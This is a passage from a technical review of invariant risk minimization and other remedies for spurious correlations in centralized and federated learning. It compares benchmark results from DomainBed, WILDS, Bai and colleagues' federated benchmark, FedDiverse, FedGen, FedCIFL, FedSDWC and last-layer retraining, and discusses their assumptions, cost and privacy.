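ERM also did better than in earlier papers. It scored 85.7% on PACS, while the best published result Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found for any method was 84.5%. They credit a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning. They add that other methods might improve with the same techniques, so their result does not refute the earlier ones. But it does mean that some reported gains over ERM came from comparing methods with a weak version of it.

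WILDS, a benchmark by Koh and colleagues, tests models on changes that occur in practice, such as new hospitals or cameras. The measures differ between datasets, but a higher score is always better. Group DRO gives more weight to environments with high loss.

| Dataset | Environment | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal photographs (iWildCam) | Camera | 31.0 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumour slides (Camelyon17) | Hospital | 70.3 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
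| Cell images (RxRx1) | Laboratory batch | 29.9 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Molecules (OGB-MolPCBA) | Molecular scaffold | 27.2 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | Identities mentioned | 56.0 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | Year and region | 32.3 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Poverty maps (PovertyMap) | Country, urban or rural | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | Reviewer | 53.8 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
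| Program code (Py150) | Code repository | 67.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

IRM did worse than ERM on eight of the nine datasets, though on the tumour slides the difference is within the variation between runs. It did better on CivilComments, where a classifier trained to recognise toxic comments can wrongly associate toxicity with the mention of a group, such as Muslims or women. The score is the classifier's lowest accuracy on either the toxic or the harmless comments that mention any one group. IRM raised it by 10 points and Group DRO by 14, but both scores remained far below ERM's average accuracy over all comments, 92.2%.

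### Choosing the penalty weight

The weight $\lambda$ can decide which feature a model uses, and the usual way of choosing it favours the shortcut. Suppose a researcher trains two models on the original coloured digits, one with $\lambda = 0$ that follows colour and one with a large $\lambda$ that follows shape. On new images from the two training environments, the first model is 85% accurate and the second is 75% accurate, so the researcher keeps the first, even though it fails when the colours reverse.

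Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three sources of validation images. Each cell gives ERM's accuracy followed by IRM's.

| Source of validation images | Coloured digits | Average of all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 52.0% / 51.8% | 67.0% / 66.0% |
| One training environment left out | 34.2% / 36.3% | 63.8% / 62.9% |
| Test environment | 58.5% / 70.2% | 68.9% / 69.2% |

The digit scores are averages, because each of the three environments served as the test set in turn. When the test set is the environment with 90% or 80% agreement, one of the two training environments has reversed colours. The colours then roughly cancel in the pooled data, and ERM should learn shape and score about 75%. ERM should follow colour and score about 10% only when the reversed environment is the test set. The average of 75%, 75% and 10% is 53%, close to the scores of both ERM and IRM in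 the first row. With this selection rule, IRM apparently failed when the reversed environment was the test set, which is the only case where it was needed.

IRM clearly beat ERM on the digits only when the validation images came from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to evaluate a method, because it requires labelled data from the environment where the model will be used. They limited access to that data to one check of the final model per setting, with no early stopping. Even with that access, IRM averaged 1.8 points less than ERM on the other six datasets.

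On the digits, holding out one training environment for validation leaves each candidate model with only one to train on, so IRM has nothing to compare. More environments would solve that problem but would not guarantee a good choice of model, because validation on the held-out environment favours shape only if colour agrees with the label less than 75% of the time there. If colour agrees with the label on 80% to 90% of images at every hospital in a federation, validation at any of them favours colour.

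*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) attributes much of the weak performance in DomainBed to this problem. In its experiments, saved versions of a model that had high accuracy on the validation set often did badly on the test set. Krueger and colleagues had suggested choosing settings on a separate collection of environments from another dataset. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that this works only if the two datasets are sufficiently related. They recommend that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to choose its settings.

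Poor validation data cannot explain all of IRM's poor results. Koh and colleagues chose settings using environments outside both the training and test sets, such as a third group of cameras, and IRM still did badly on most of WILDS.

### Whether the benchmarks contain shortcuts

A penalty against shortcuts can help only if a shortcut is harmful. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in six of their seven datasets, the environment changes how images look but probably not how an image relates to its label. For example, a sketch and a photograph of a horse have the same correct label. The exception is the coloured digits dataset, where the label associated with red depends on the environment. This fits Ahuja and colleagues' result that ERM and IRM converge to the same predictor when environments differ only in their inputs.

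Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubt that some of the tasks are realistic, because someone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect and label a few. They suggest medical images from different hospitals as a better test.

A large drop in accuracy does not prove that a dataset contains a shortcut, because the new environment may be harder. In the WILDS wheat images, for example, some regions grow wheat more densely, which makes individual heads harder to detect. Koh and colleagues checked for this where they could by adding data from the test environments to the training set. On the wheat images, this raised the score on the same test environments from 49.6 to 63.3, so the test images were not too hard for the network. But the added data could have taught the network about unfamiliar wheat varieties or lighting without correcting any shortcut.

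In the cell-image dataset, each training batch contains exactly one image for each of the 1,139 treatments. Recognising the batch gives no information about the treatment, so the scanner-mark shortcut cannot arise between batches. IRM's score on this dataset was less than a third of ERM's, which shows how much a penalty can lower performance when there may be little for it to remove.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* draws a similar distinction. It argues that simple shortcuts with a strongly varying relation to the label, such as colour in digits or background in the waterbird images, suit methods that use group labels. Subtle changes in many features at once, as in DomainBed, suit them less well. But its own test on coloured digits gave IRM only a small advantage:

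| Training images | ERM | IRM | Trained on grey images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |

With 500 images, IRM's lead of 3 points was only slightly larger than the variation between runs. Using four times as much data raised ERM's score by 21 points. The shortcut in this version must have been much weaker than in the original experiment, where ERM scored 17.1%.

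Strong shortcuts can also defeat methods that look for features common to all environments. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) compared methods on waterbirds, coloured digits and CelebA (celebrity photographs), giving each method a few unlabelled images from the test environment. Most did not generalise well, and some did worse than ERM. The paper attributes this to the way many of them match the overall distribution of features across environments, which can align backgrounds or colours instead of objects. Its own method beat ERM by 38.9 points on waterbirds and 49.5 on CelebA, but by only 6.6 on the digits. Access to images from the test environment makes this problem easier than the one a federation faces when a new hospital joins.

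Shortcut learning persists in larger pretrained models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on data with varying shares of examples that contained a misleading shortcut, then tested them on kinds of shortcut absent from the training data. As the share rose, accuracy on examples with these unfamiliar shortcuts improved, but accuracy on ordinary examples fell. This suggests that some of the models' ordinary accuracy had depended on shortcuts. The experiment changed the training data but kept the usual objective, so it provides no evidence about whether an invariance penalty would work on models of this size.

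### A benchmark with 100 clients

Bai and colleagues brought this kind of comparison to federated learning, with 14 methods, counting FedAvg, and seven datasets. They divided most of the datasets among 100 clients, using a setting $s$ to control how much the clients differed. The number of examples that client $c$ receives from environment $d$ is

$$n_{d,c} = s\,\frac{n_d}{C} + (1-s)\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[d \in \mathcal{D}_c]}{m_d}\,n_d$$

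Here $n_d$ is the number of examples in environment $d$, $C$ is the number of clients, $\mathcal{D}_c$ is the set of client $c$'s main environments, and $m_d$ is the number of clients that have $d$ as a main environment. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if $d$ is in $\mathcal{D}_c$ and 0 otherwise. At $s = 1$ all clients have the same mixture, and at $s = 0$ each has data only from its main environments.

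The PACS training images consist of 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches. At $s = 0.1$, a client whose main style is cartoons gets about 59 cartoons and 4 sketches, some of which go to validation and testing. Bai and colleagues ran IRM separately at each client, so the penalty for sketches at this client depends on three or four images.

Settings and stopping times were chosen using an environment that was in neither the training set nor the test set. The table compares methods at $s = 0.1$. AFL, like Group DRO, gives more weight to environments with a high loss. Scaffold corrects for differences between clients' updates but has no invariance penalty and does not use environment labels.

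| Dataset | Measure | FedAvg | IRM | AFL | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Accuracy | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| IWildCam | Macro F1 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Py150 | Accuracy on class and method names | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| CelebA | Probably worst-group accuracy | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| CivilComments | Probably worst-group accuracy | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

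On the seventh dataset, handwritten characters from different writers, FedAvg scored 0.84 and IRM 0.82.

Bai and colleagues label all these scores "test accuracy", but their appendix gives macro F1 for IWildCam, a score that counts rare species as much as common ones. They do not state the measure for CelebA or CivilComments, though the results suggest worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour, FedProx scored 0.00 when each client had one environment. The model is much more likely to have misclassified every photograph from one combination of hair colour and gender, which would give a worst-group accuracy of zero, than every photograph in the test set. On CivilComments, central ERM scored 0.54 and central IRM 0.64, close to the worst-group scores of 56.0% and 66.3% in WILDS.

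In the federated tests on CelebA, nine methods beat ERM at $s = 0.1$. FedDG, which shares some frequency information about the images, had the smallest lead, at 0.53 against 0.52 for ERM. Yet Bai and colleagues write that only FedDG beat ERM on CelebA. A separate summary of the gaps between methods agrees with the scores, so the mistake is probably in the written commentary.

### Clients with only one environment

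Bai and colleagues give no results for IRM on most datasets at $s = 0$. They explain that methods designed for central training reduce to the ordinary federated algorithm when each client has a single environment. This is exactly true of penalties that measure differences between environments, such as CORAL's, which have no second environment to compare, and of Group DRO, which has only one environment to weight.

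The IRMv1 penalty leaves the client's best model unchanged, but it can still change the path training takes. It probably did so in the rotated-digit test where Fed-IRM with many local steps fell far behind FedAvg. Leaving out IRM at $s = 0$ therefore excludes a case where IRM might have done worse than FedAvg.

The missing IWildCam results suggest that the number of clients varied. If the 243 cameras were split among 100 clients, most clients would have two or three cameras even at $s = 0$, so IRM could compare them. But the appendix gives 243 clients for this dataset, which would mean one camera per client.

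On Py150, the training data come from thousands of code repositories, so every client has many environments even at $s = 0$. IRM scored 0.63 and FedAvg 0.64.

### Why IRM did better on two datasets

In both benchmarks, IRM beat ERM where the environment labels record a suspected shortcut. The environments are based on gender in CelebA, where gender correlates with hair colour, and on the identities mentioned in each comment in CivilComments. On the other datasets, an environment is a picture style, a camera, a hospital or a code repository, and nobody has shown that any of these predicts the label. A natural explanation is that penalties help when environment labels correspond to the shortcut and hurt otherwise.

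The second half of this explanation is too strong. IRM and FedAvg scored the same on Camelyon17 and Py150 at $s = 0.1$. When Bai and colleagues trained centrally, IRM scored 0.92 on PACS and 0.32 on IWildCam, while ERM scored 0.94 and 0.34. Most of IRM's disadvantage on PACS and IWildCam appeared only after the team divided the data among clients.

The first half is also doubtful, because IRM's theory does not predict the gain on CelebA. If the two environments are men and women, gender is constant within each, like the scanner marks in the earlier example, so a model can use gender and still satisfy the invariance condition.

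The gain could instead come from weighting. IRM adds up the average loss from each environment, so a small environment counts as much as a large one. Bai and colleagues list CelebA with two environments in one place and four in another, and four would match the number of combinations of hair colour and gender. If those combinations were the environments, equal weights alone would help the rarest one, which often determines worst-group accuracy. Running IRM with the same weights but $\lambda = 0$ would show how much the penalty adds.

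AFL's result on CelebA supports this interpretation, since it scored 0.83 without an invariance penalty, compared with 0.74 for IRM. The results on CivilComments are less clear. AFL and Group DRO both scored 0.47, below IRM's 0.53, while MMD, which penalises differences between the environments' feature distributions, scored highest at 0.61. In central training, however, Group DRO matched IRM in Bai and colleagues' tests and beat it in WILDS.

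Incomplete training probably also explains part of the gains. On CelebA, central ERM scored 0.77 and FedAvg scored 0.61 when all clients had the same mixture of data, so differences between clients cannot have caused the drop. Scaffold, which changes only how the clients' updates combine, raised the score to 0.73. On CivilComments, where training lasted only ten rounds, FedAvg fell from 0.54 to 0.36 even with identical mixtures. IRM fell less, from 0.64 to 0.59, so it may have reached a useful model in fewer rounds.

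Training difficulties may also explain why IRM did worse on PACS. Bai and colleagues varied the number of clients on this dataset and found that IRM and similar methods did much worse with more than about ten clients, even when all clients had the same mixture. FedAvg hardly changed. With more clients, each has fewer images to estimate the penalty from.

But noise in IRM's penalty is unlikely to fully explain its results on PACS. At $s = 0.1$, IRM, MMD and CORAL scored 0.856, 0.855 and 0.856, with almost the same variation between runs, although they penalise different things. Scores this close suggest a common cause, such as the image sampling method or learning rate all three used.

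Results on IWildCam show the effect of tuning. In central training, IRM's macro F1 was 15.1 in WILDS and 32.1 in Bai and colleagues' tests, while ERM's was 31.0 and 34.3. The 17-point difference in IRM's score between these two careful benchmarks is larger than the gap between IRM and FedAvg in the federated test.

The choice of measure also complicates the comparison. CelebA and CivilComments are the only two datasets whose environment labels record a suspected shortcut, and probably the only two scored by worst-group accuracy. A method that gave up some average accuracy to help the weakest group would score well on these two datasets and poorly on the others, whether or not it had learned invariant features. Reporting both measures on every dataset would separate the two effects.

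### Measuring how hard a dataset is

Bai and colleagues measured how much each dataset's new environments reduce performance. They divided ERM's score on the test environments by its score after adding some data from those environments to the training set:

| Dataset | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 1.000 |
| CivilComments | 0.984 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.969 |
| Py150 | 0.969 |
| PACS | 0.960 |
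| CelebA | 0.661 |
| IWildCam | 0.449 |

A ratio near 1 means that ERM would gain little from training on data from the test environments, so on several of these datasets a better method could improve only slightly on ERM. This may explain the small differences between methods on Camelyon17 and Py150.

However, the ratio can completely fail to detect a shortcut. CivilComments has a ratio of 0.984, yet central IRM improved on ERM by 0.10. The training data already contain comments about every group, so adding more of the same does not remove ERM's bias. The ratio helps find unfamiliar environments but is a poor guide to spurious correlations within familiar ones.

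### Newer federated comparisons

Later researchers have mostly compared federated methods on changes in image style. In *FedRD*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested their method against seven others, including FedIIR. Averaged over the held-out environments, FedIIR beat FedAvg by 6.1 points on VLCS, 7.1 on OfficeHome and 3.6 on Mini-DomainNet, a smaller version of DomainNet.

The size of FedIIR's lead on PACS is uncertain. FedAvg's four scores average 61.5%, but the paper reports an average of 64.6%, and two of the four scores are identical, which suggests a copying error. The scores of two other methods also match each other exactly on every part of OfficeHome. The main comparison on PACS used five local passes per round, the worst of the three settings tested for FedAvg. With one pass, FedAvg scored 66.9%, only 2.3 points below the average of FedIIR's four scores.

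These leads are also small compared with how much FedAvg's accuracy varies between papers. In *Federated Domain Generalization with Latent Space Inversion* (2025), FedAvg averaged 82.3% on PACS, above the 71.5% that the best method reached in *FedRD*. A researcher can therefore gain more accuracy by changing the network or training schedule than by using any of the methods compared.

The ranking of methods can also differ between comparisons. FedSR, which uses two penalties that each client can compute alone, beat FedAvg on all four datasets in *FedRD*. Bai and colleagues found it to be one of the worst methods on PACS in their benchmark, where it scored 0.55 at $s = 0.1$ compared with 0.96 for FedAvg. They also found that FedSR fails beyond 20 clients, so the number of clients may explain the reversal.

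*HFedATM* (2025) divided data among clients in the same way as Bai and colleagues, at the same three values of $s$, and compared FedAvg, FedProx, FedSR and FedIIR. It aimed to improve how a federation with intermediate servers merges models, so it does not replicate Bai and colleagues' test of IRM. A direct check of the CelebA result would train FedAvg and IRM to convergence with the same environment weights and report average and worst-group accuracy for each.

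## Client selection, reweighting and feature selection

In Bai and colleagues' benchmark, AFL beat IRM on CelebA without an invariance penalty. Several other remedies for shortcuts also omit the penalty. Some reweight clients or examples, and others change which features the model can use. How well they work depends largely on what information the clients already have about the shortcut.

### Minimising the worst loss

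AFL (agnostic federated learning) looks for one model that works for any mixture of the clients' distributions, as Venkateswaran, Isahagian and colleagues (2022) describe it in *FedGen*. With $R_k$ as client *k*'s loss, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda}\ \sum_k \lambda_k R_k(\theta), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k \lambda_k = 1$$

A weighted average is never larger than its largest term, so the worst mixture puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss. AFL therefore minimises the worst client's loss. Group DRO instead minimises the worst group's loss, where each group is usually a combination of label and suspected shortcut. In practice it optimises a softer version of the maximum group loss, according to *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022).

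AFL fails when every client has the same shortcut. In the original colour example, the client with 80% agreement has the higher loss, so AFL returns the best model for that client. This lowers the weight on colour from 1.73 under ERM to 1.39, which is still larger than the weight on shape. Venkateswaran and colleagues make the same objection, that AFL treats every correlation in the training data as invariant, but they did not include AFL in their experiments.

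Group DRO stops the model from relying on colour in this example. A positive weight on colour raises the loss in groups where colour and label disagree, and a negative weight raises it in groups where they agree, so the model gets the lowest worst-group loss by using shape alone. But someone has to record the colour of every training image, a requirement that Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

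A federation already has the group labels that group DRO needs when the shortcut is a mark that identifies the client. In the scanner-mark example, ERM's model has the same loss at both hospitals. Any other model has a higher average loss, and therefore a higher loss at one or both hospitals, so AFL yields the same model as ERM. Group DRO with a group for each combination of hospital and diagnosis gives equal weight to sick and healthy patients at both hospitals. The mark then no longer helps predict the diagnosis, and the model uses shape. Each hospital can assign these groups because it knows its own identity and its patients' diagnoses. The invariance condition also picks the wrong feature in this case.

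### FedDiverse: choosing complementary clients

When only some clients take part in each round, the server can change the mix of training data by choosing among them. FedDiverse, the method that Németh and colleagues proposed along with their measures of spurious correlation, chooses clients whose data are unbalanced in different ways. It does not require anyone to label the shortcut. Before the main training, each client estimates how its images divide between labels and shortcut values:

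1. The clients train a shared model briefly with FedAvg, for one round in the main experiments.
2. Each client trains a deliberately biased copy on its own data. The loss is $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Compared with the usual loss, it multiplies each example's gradient by $p^q$. With $q = 0.3$, an image at $p = 0.1$ keeps half its usual influence and one at $p = 0.9$ keeps 97%, so the copy concentrates on easy patterns.
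3. Within each label, the client assumes that the images the copy classifies correctly have the common shortcut value, and that the others have the rare one.
4. The client takes the label for which these two sets are closest in size and trains a classifier to tell them apart. It uses this classifier to assign a shortcut value to the images with other labels.

The client computes three scores between 0 and 1 from the resulting counts and sends them to the server. The first is the spurious-correlation score from earlier. The other two measure imbalance in the labels, $1 - H(Y)/\log|\mathcal{Y}|$, and in the shortcut attribute, $1 - H(A)/\log|\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of possible values.

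The server picks clients in threes. It draws the first with probability proportional to one of the scores, such as spurious correlation. The second is the client whose score vector has the smallest dot product with the first client's. The third is the client whose score vector best matches the cross product of the first two, which is perpendicular to both. The sign of a cross product depends on the order of the vectors, so the published formula can favour the client with the least, rather than the most, of the imbalance that the first two lack.

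The scores also omit the direction of a shortcut. In one test federation, colour or background agreed with the label 90% of the time at 15 clients and 10% of the time at one. That client could do the most to counteract the shortcut, but it has the same three scores as the other 15.

### Results on birds, dogs and digits

Németh and colleagues compared FedDiverse with random selection and with POW-D, which picks the clients where the current model has the highest loss. Spawrious is a set of generated pictures of dogs on beaches or snow. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

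| Dataset | Random | POW-D | FedDiverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 42.4% | 56.8% | 54.1% |
| Spawrious, spurious correlation | 86.3% | 89.1% | 88.0% |
| Spawrious, unequal labels | 87.6% | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, unequal labels, 100 clients | 87.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Spawrious, unequal backgrounds | 85.9% | 86.9% | 87.3% |
| Spawrious, four breeds | 84.0% | 83.5% | 86.1% |
| Coloured digits | 92.0% | 92.9% | 94.0% |

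FedDiverse beat random selection on every dataset, but on Spawrious only by 1.4 to 4.3 points, with standard deviations of up to 2.6 points over three runs. POW-D did slightly better than FedDiverse on Waterbirds and on the Spawrious set with a spurious correlation. POW-D can find the client with the reversed shortcut because a model that relies on the shortcut has a high loss on that client's data. However, the coloured digits were split across clients in the same way, and FedDiverse did better on those.

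The distribution of the bird images helps explain the large gain on Waterbirds. Five of the 30 clients held 190 of the 240 images of birds on unusual backgrounds. When clients are selected at random, about 5% of the images in a round show such birds. If all five clients take part along with four others, the share rises to about 14%. In a simulation where the server knew the true scores, FedDiverse chose three of the five in every round. If a federation's images of this kind were spread evenly across clients, there would be no such clients to choose.

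The gain also mostly recovers the accuracy lost in federated training. The same network had a worst-group accuracy of 55.1% when trained on the pooled bird images for ten passes. A larger network, ResNet-50, reached 62.6% with random client selection and 67.8% with FedDiverse.

The clients' estimates were rough on Waterbirds, at a distance of about 0.5 from the true scores, and more preliminary training hardly reduced this distance. Using the true scores raised worst-group accuracy from 54.1% to 58.9%. The procedure also assumes a single shortcut attribute with two values. Like EIIL, it is vulnerable when the biased copy learns the stable feature, because the scores then describe the wrong attribute.

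### FedGen: masking unstable inputs

FedGen, by Venkateswaran and colleagues, tries to identify shortcuts by how much their weights move during training. In the original colour example, the clients' best weights differ for colour but not for shape, so local training keeps pulling the weight on colour in different directions while the weight on shape can settle. FedGen multiplies each input feature $i$ by a mask $\sigma(m_i)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and each client updates

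$$m_i \leftarrow m_i + \bar v - \alpha v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the recent variance of the feature's weight, $\bar v$ is the average variance over all features, and $\alpha$ is a setting. If $\alpha = 1$ and the variances are 0.01 for shape and 0.03 for colour, the mask value rises by 0.01 for shape and falls by 0.01 for colour. The server averages the clients' masks along with their models. Each client also adds a penalty modelled on IRM's to its loss.

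The variance of a feature's weight is an imperfect sign of instability. A useful feature's weight also moves while the model is learning it, so FedGen waits for some warm-up epochs before updating the masks. The variance also depends on the feature's scale. If a feature's values become ten times larger, its weight becomes ten times smaller and the variance 100 times smaller, so a mask could keep a shortcut because its values are large.

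Venkateswaran and colleagues added shortcuts to five datasets of text, sensor readings and administrative records, spread over 30 to 120 clients. The shortcut agreed with the label at least 80% of the time in the training data and at most 10% of the time in the test data. The last column shows results for FedAvg trained on data without the shortcut.

| Task (shortcut) | FedAvg | FedGen | FedAvg, no shortcut |
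|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences (punctuation) | 9.6% | 60.9% | 62.5% |
| News topics (punctuation) | 61.3% | 82.3% | 82.8% |
| Physical activity (phone model) | 70.1% | 87.5% | 89.9% |
| Water contamination (humidity) | 63.8% | 85.6% | 88.1% |
| Farm payments (area of farm) | 71.7% | 86.1% | 88.7% |

FedGen came within 3 points of the last column on every task, which is strong evidence that it suppressed the planted shortcuts. Removing either the masks or the penalty lowered accuracy to about FedAvg's level, so the method needed both. Unlike Fed-IRM, FedGen often improved with longer local training.

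These shortcuts were easy to mask, however. In the sentiment data, for example, the punctuation mark was a separate input from the sentence, so a single multiplier could switch it off. A scanner's mark on an X-ray is part of the image, so removing it would mean masking pixels. That would work only if the mark always appeared in the same place, and it would also remove any part of the lung behind the mark.

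### FedCIFL: balancing the other features

*Federated Causally Invariant Feature Learning* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces FedCIFL, which also selects among the original inputs, but by each feature's estimated causal effect on the label. The method first reweights a client's examples so that those with and without a feature are alike in other respects.

For example, suppose a hospital has records for 100 patients: 40 had a severe cough and a bedside X-ray, 40 had neither, 10 had only the cough and 10 had only the bedside X-ray. The disease occurs in 75% of patients with the cough and 25% of those without it, regardless of where the X-ray took place. In the raw data, 65% of patients with a bedside X-ray have the disease, compared with 35% of the others. Giving each patient in the two groups of 40 a weight of 0.625 and each patient in the two groups of 10 a weight of 2.5 makes all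 four groups count equally. The weighted disease rate is 50% with or without a bedside X-ray, so the X-ray's location no longer predicts the disease.

FedCIFL learns one set of weights that balances all features. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses the inputs, to cope with small samples. A weighted logistic regression then estimates each feature's effect. Each client reports these effects and the features whose effects fall below a threshold. The server chooses how many features to drop, usually the number that clients report most often, and drops those with the smallest total effects. The clients repeat the process with the remaining features until there is nothing left to drop. Removing irrelevant features makes the next round of balancing easier.

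FedCIFL can work even if all clients have the same distribution, whereas an invariance penalty needs clients to differ. But FedCIFL assumes that once the causal features are known, the other features add no information about the label. This assumption fails in the original example because colour still predicts the label among images with the same shape. Colour would therefore still appear to have a large effect after being balanced against shape, and FedCIFL would keep it.

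Guo, Yu and colleagues trained FedCIFL on Amazon reviews of three kinds of product and tested it on reviews of a fourth. Its accuracy averaged 80.1% over four such tests, against 76.4% for the best competitor. All the competitors were feature-selection methods, so the comparison does not show whether FedCIFL beats an invariance penalty, or even FedAvg with every feature. The reviews also contained no planted shortcut.

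### Keeping unstable features

Removing every unstable feature can waste information. *FedSDWC* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that no network separates stable from unstable features perfectly, so a strict method would also discard some of an object's meaning.

A model can gain from limited use of colour. Suppose it puts a weight of 1.10 on shape and 0.5 on colour. Shape still decides every prediction, so accuracy is 75% at every client, and colour changes only the confidence. Compared with using shape alone, this lowers the loss from 0.56 to 0.43 where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, but raises it to 0.74 where colour agrees 10% of the time. The benefit therefore depends on how often new clients resemble the old ones.

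FedSDWC divides an image's representation into a mostly invariant part $x_s$ and a variable part $x_z$, and lets the variable part have a weak influence on the prediction. To keep that influence weak, it adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the variable part and penalises any change in the predicted probabilities $q$:

$$L_{ic} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(y \mid x_s, x_z)\ \|\ q(y \mid x_s, x_z + \alpha\epsilon)\big)\big]$$

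KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. A larger $\alpha$ adds more noise, which makes the model rely less on $x_z$. This penalty does not compare clients, so it weakens all features in $x_z$, whether useful or misleading, and does nothing about a shortcut in $x_s$.

In the 2025 preprint of *FedSDWC*, Huang and colleagues tested the method on ten clients with very different mixes of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. FedSDWC averaged 86.5% accuracy across clean images and 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and snow, compared with 83.5% for the next best method, 53.9% for FedIIR and 53.4% for FedAvg. But it led FedAvg by 26 points on clean images alone, so much of its advantage was not specific to corrupted images. When the clients' labels differed less, that lead was 5.5 points. On PACS, FedSDWC scored 82.6%, compared with 71.9% for FedIIR and 71.5% for FedAvg.

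FedSDWC also trains on images altered by Fourier augmentation, which could explain some of its robustness. More importantly, blur and snow did not predict the label in these tests, so the results do not show whether a model can safely keep an unstable feature whose relation to the label reverses.

### Retraining only the last layer

An ERM network may already compute the stable feature but give it too little weight. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) gives this as the hypothesis behind deep feature reweighting, which freezes a trained network and retrains its last layer on data with equal-sized groups. In the colour example, colour agrees with the label half the time in such data, so retraining would reduce the weight on colour from 1.73 to zero and leave the weight on shape at 1.10.

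The balanced data can be a small held-out set, so people need to label far fewer images than for Group DRO. Earlier work had found that retraining could help even when the held-out data were an unbalanced sample of the training set. Hill and colleagues found that retraining helped greatly when the held-out set had better group balance than the training set, but did not improve on ERM when the balance was the same. Their experiments did not support their initial explanation, which was based on how the features of training images cluster by class.

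Some versions improve the balance without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting gives each held-out image a weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma p}$, where $p$ is the first model's probability for the correct label, and adjusts for class size. With $\gamma = 4$, an image at $p = 0.1$ counts about 25 times as much as one from the same class at $p = 0.9$. If the first model relies on a shortcut, images that contradict the shortcut get the most weight.

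Retraining the last layer cannot restore a feature that the network never learned. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it could raise worst-group accuracy, but the model remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

These studies used centralized training, and their results may not carry over to a federation. The procedure would take few resources to federate. For two classes, the last layer of a ResNet-50 has about 4,000 parameters, compared with some 25 million in the whole network. Clients could train this layer with FedAvg, weighting their held-out images so that the groups balance across the federation. They would all need to use the same weights, which they could compute, for example, by adding up their group counts.

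### Assumptions, cost and privacy

| Method | Main assumption or requirement | Extra cost | Extra information from clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1, one local step | The shortcut's relation to the label varies between clients | Many more rounds | None |
| AFL | New clients resemble mixtures of the old ones | Small | Each client's loss |
| Group DRO | Group labels for all training data | Labelling | Loss for each group |
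| FedDiverse | One two-valued shortcut that is easy to learn | Two short training runs per client | Three scores, sent once |
| FedGen | The shortcut has its own inputs and an unsettled weight | Small | Masks |
| FedCIFL | Causal features make the others uninformative | Repeated balancing | Feature effects and lists |
| FedSDWC | The network can mostly separate stable features | Extra networks | Their parameters |
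| Last-layer retraining | The network has learned the stable feature | Usually some group labels | Last-layer updates |

Even small messages can reveal private information about a client. With two labels, a label-imbalance score of 0.53 in FedDiverse reveals that a hospital's disease prevalence is either 10% or 90%, and the nature of the disease usually makes it clear which is right. Secure aggregation cannot hide these scores, because the server must see each client's scores to choose between clients. AFL has the same problem, because its server must see each client's loss. Group DRO needs only the total loss and number of examples in each group, and FedGen needs only the average masks, so both could use secure aggregation, which shows the server only sums.

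The experiments on FedDiverse, FedGen and FedCIFL did not compare them with an invariance penalty. The FedSDWC experiments included one, FedIIR, but used data without a planted shortcut. In the original colour example, an invariance penalty has an advantage in principle if nobody has recorded colour, because IRMv1 can remove the shortcut. Selecting clients or giving them positive weights cannot, as noted for V-REx.
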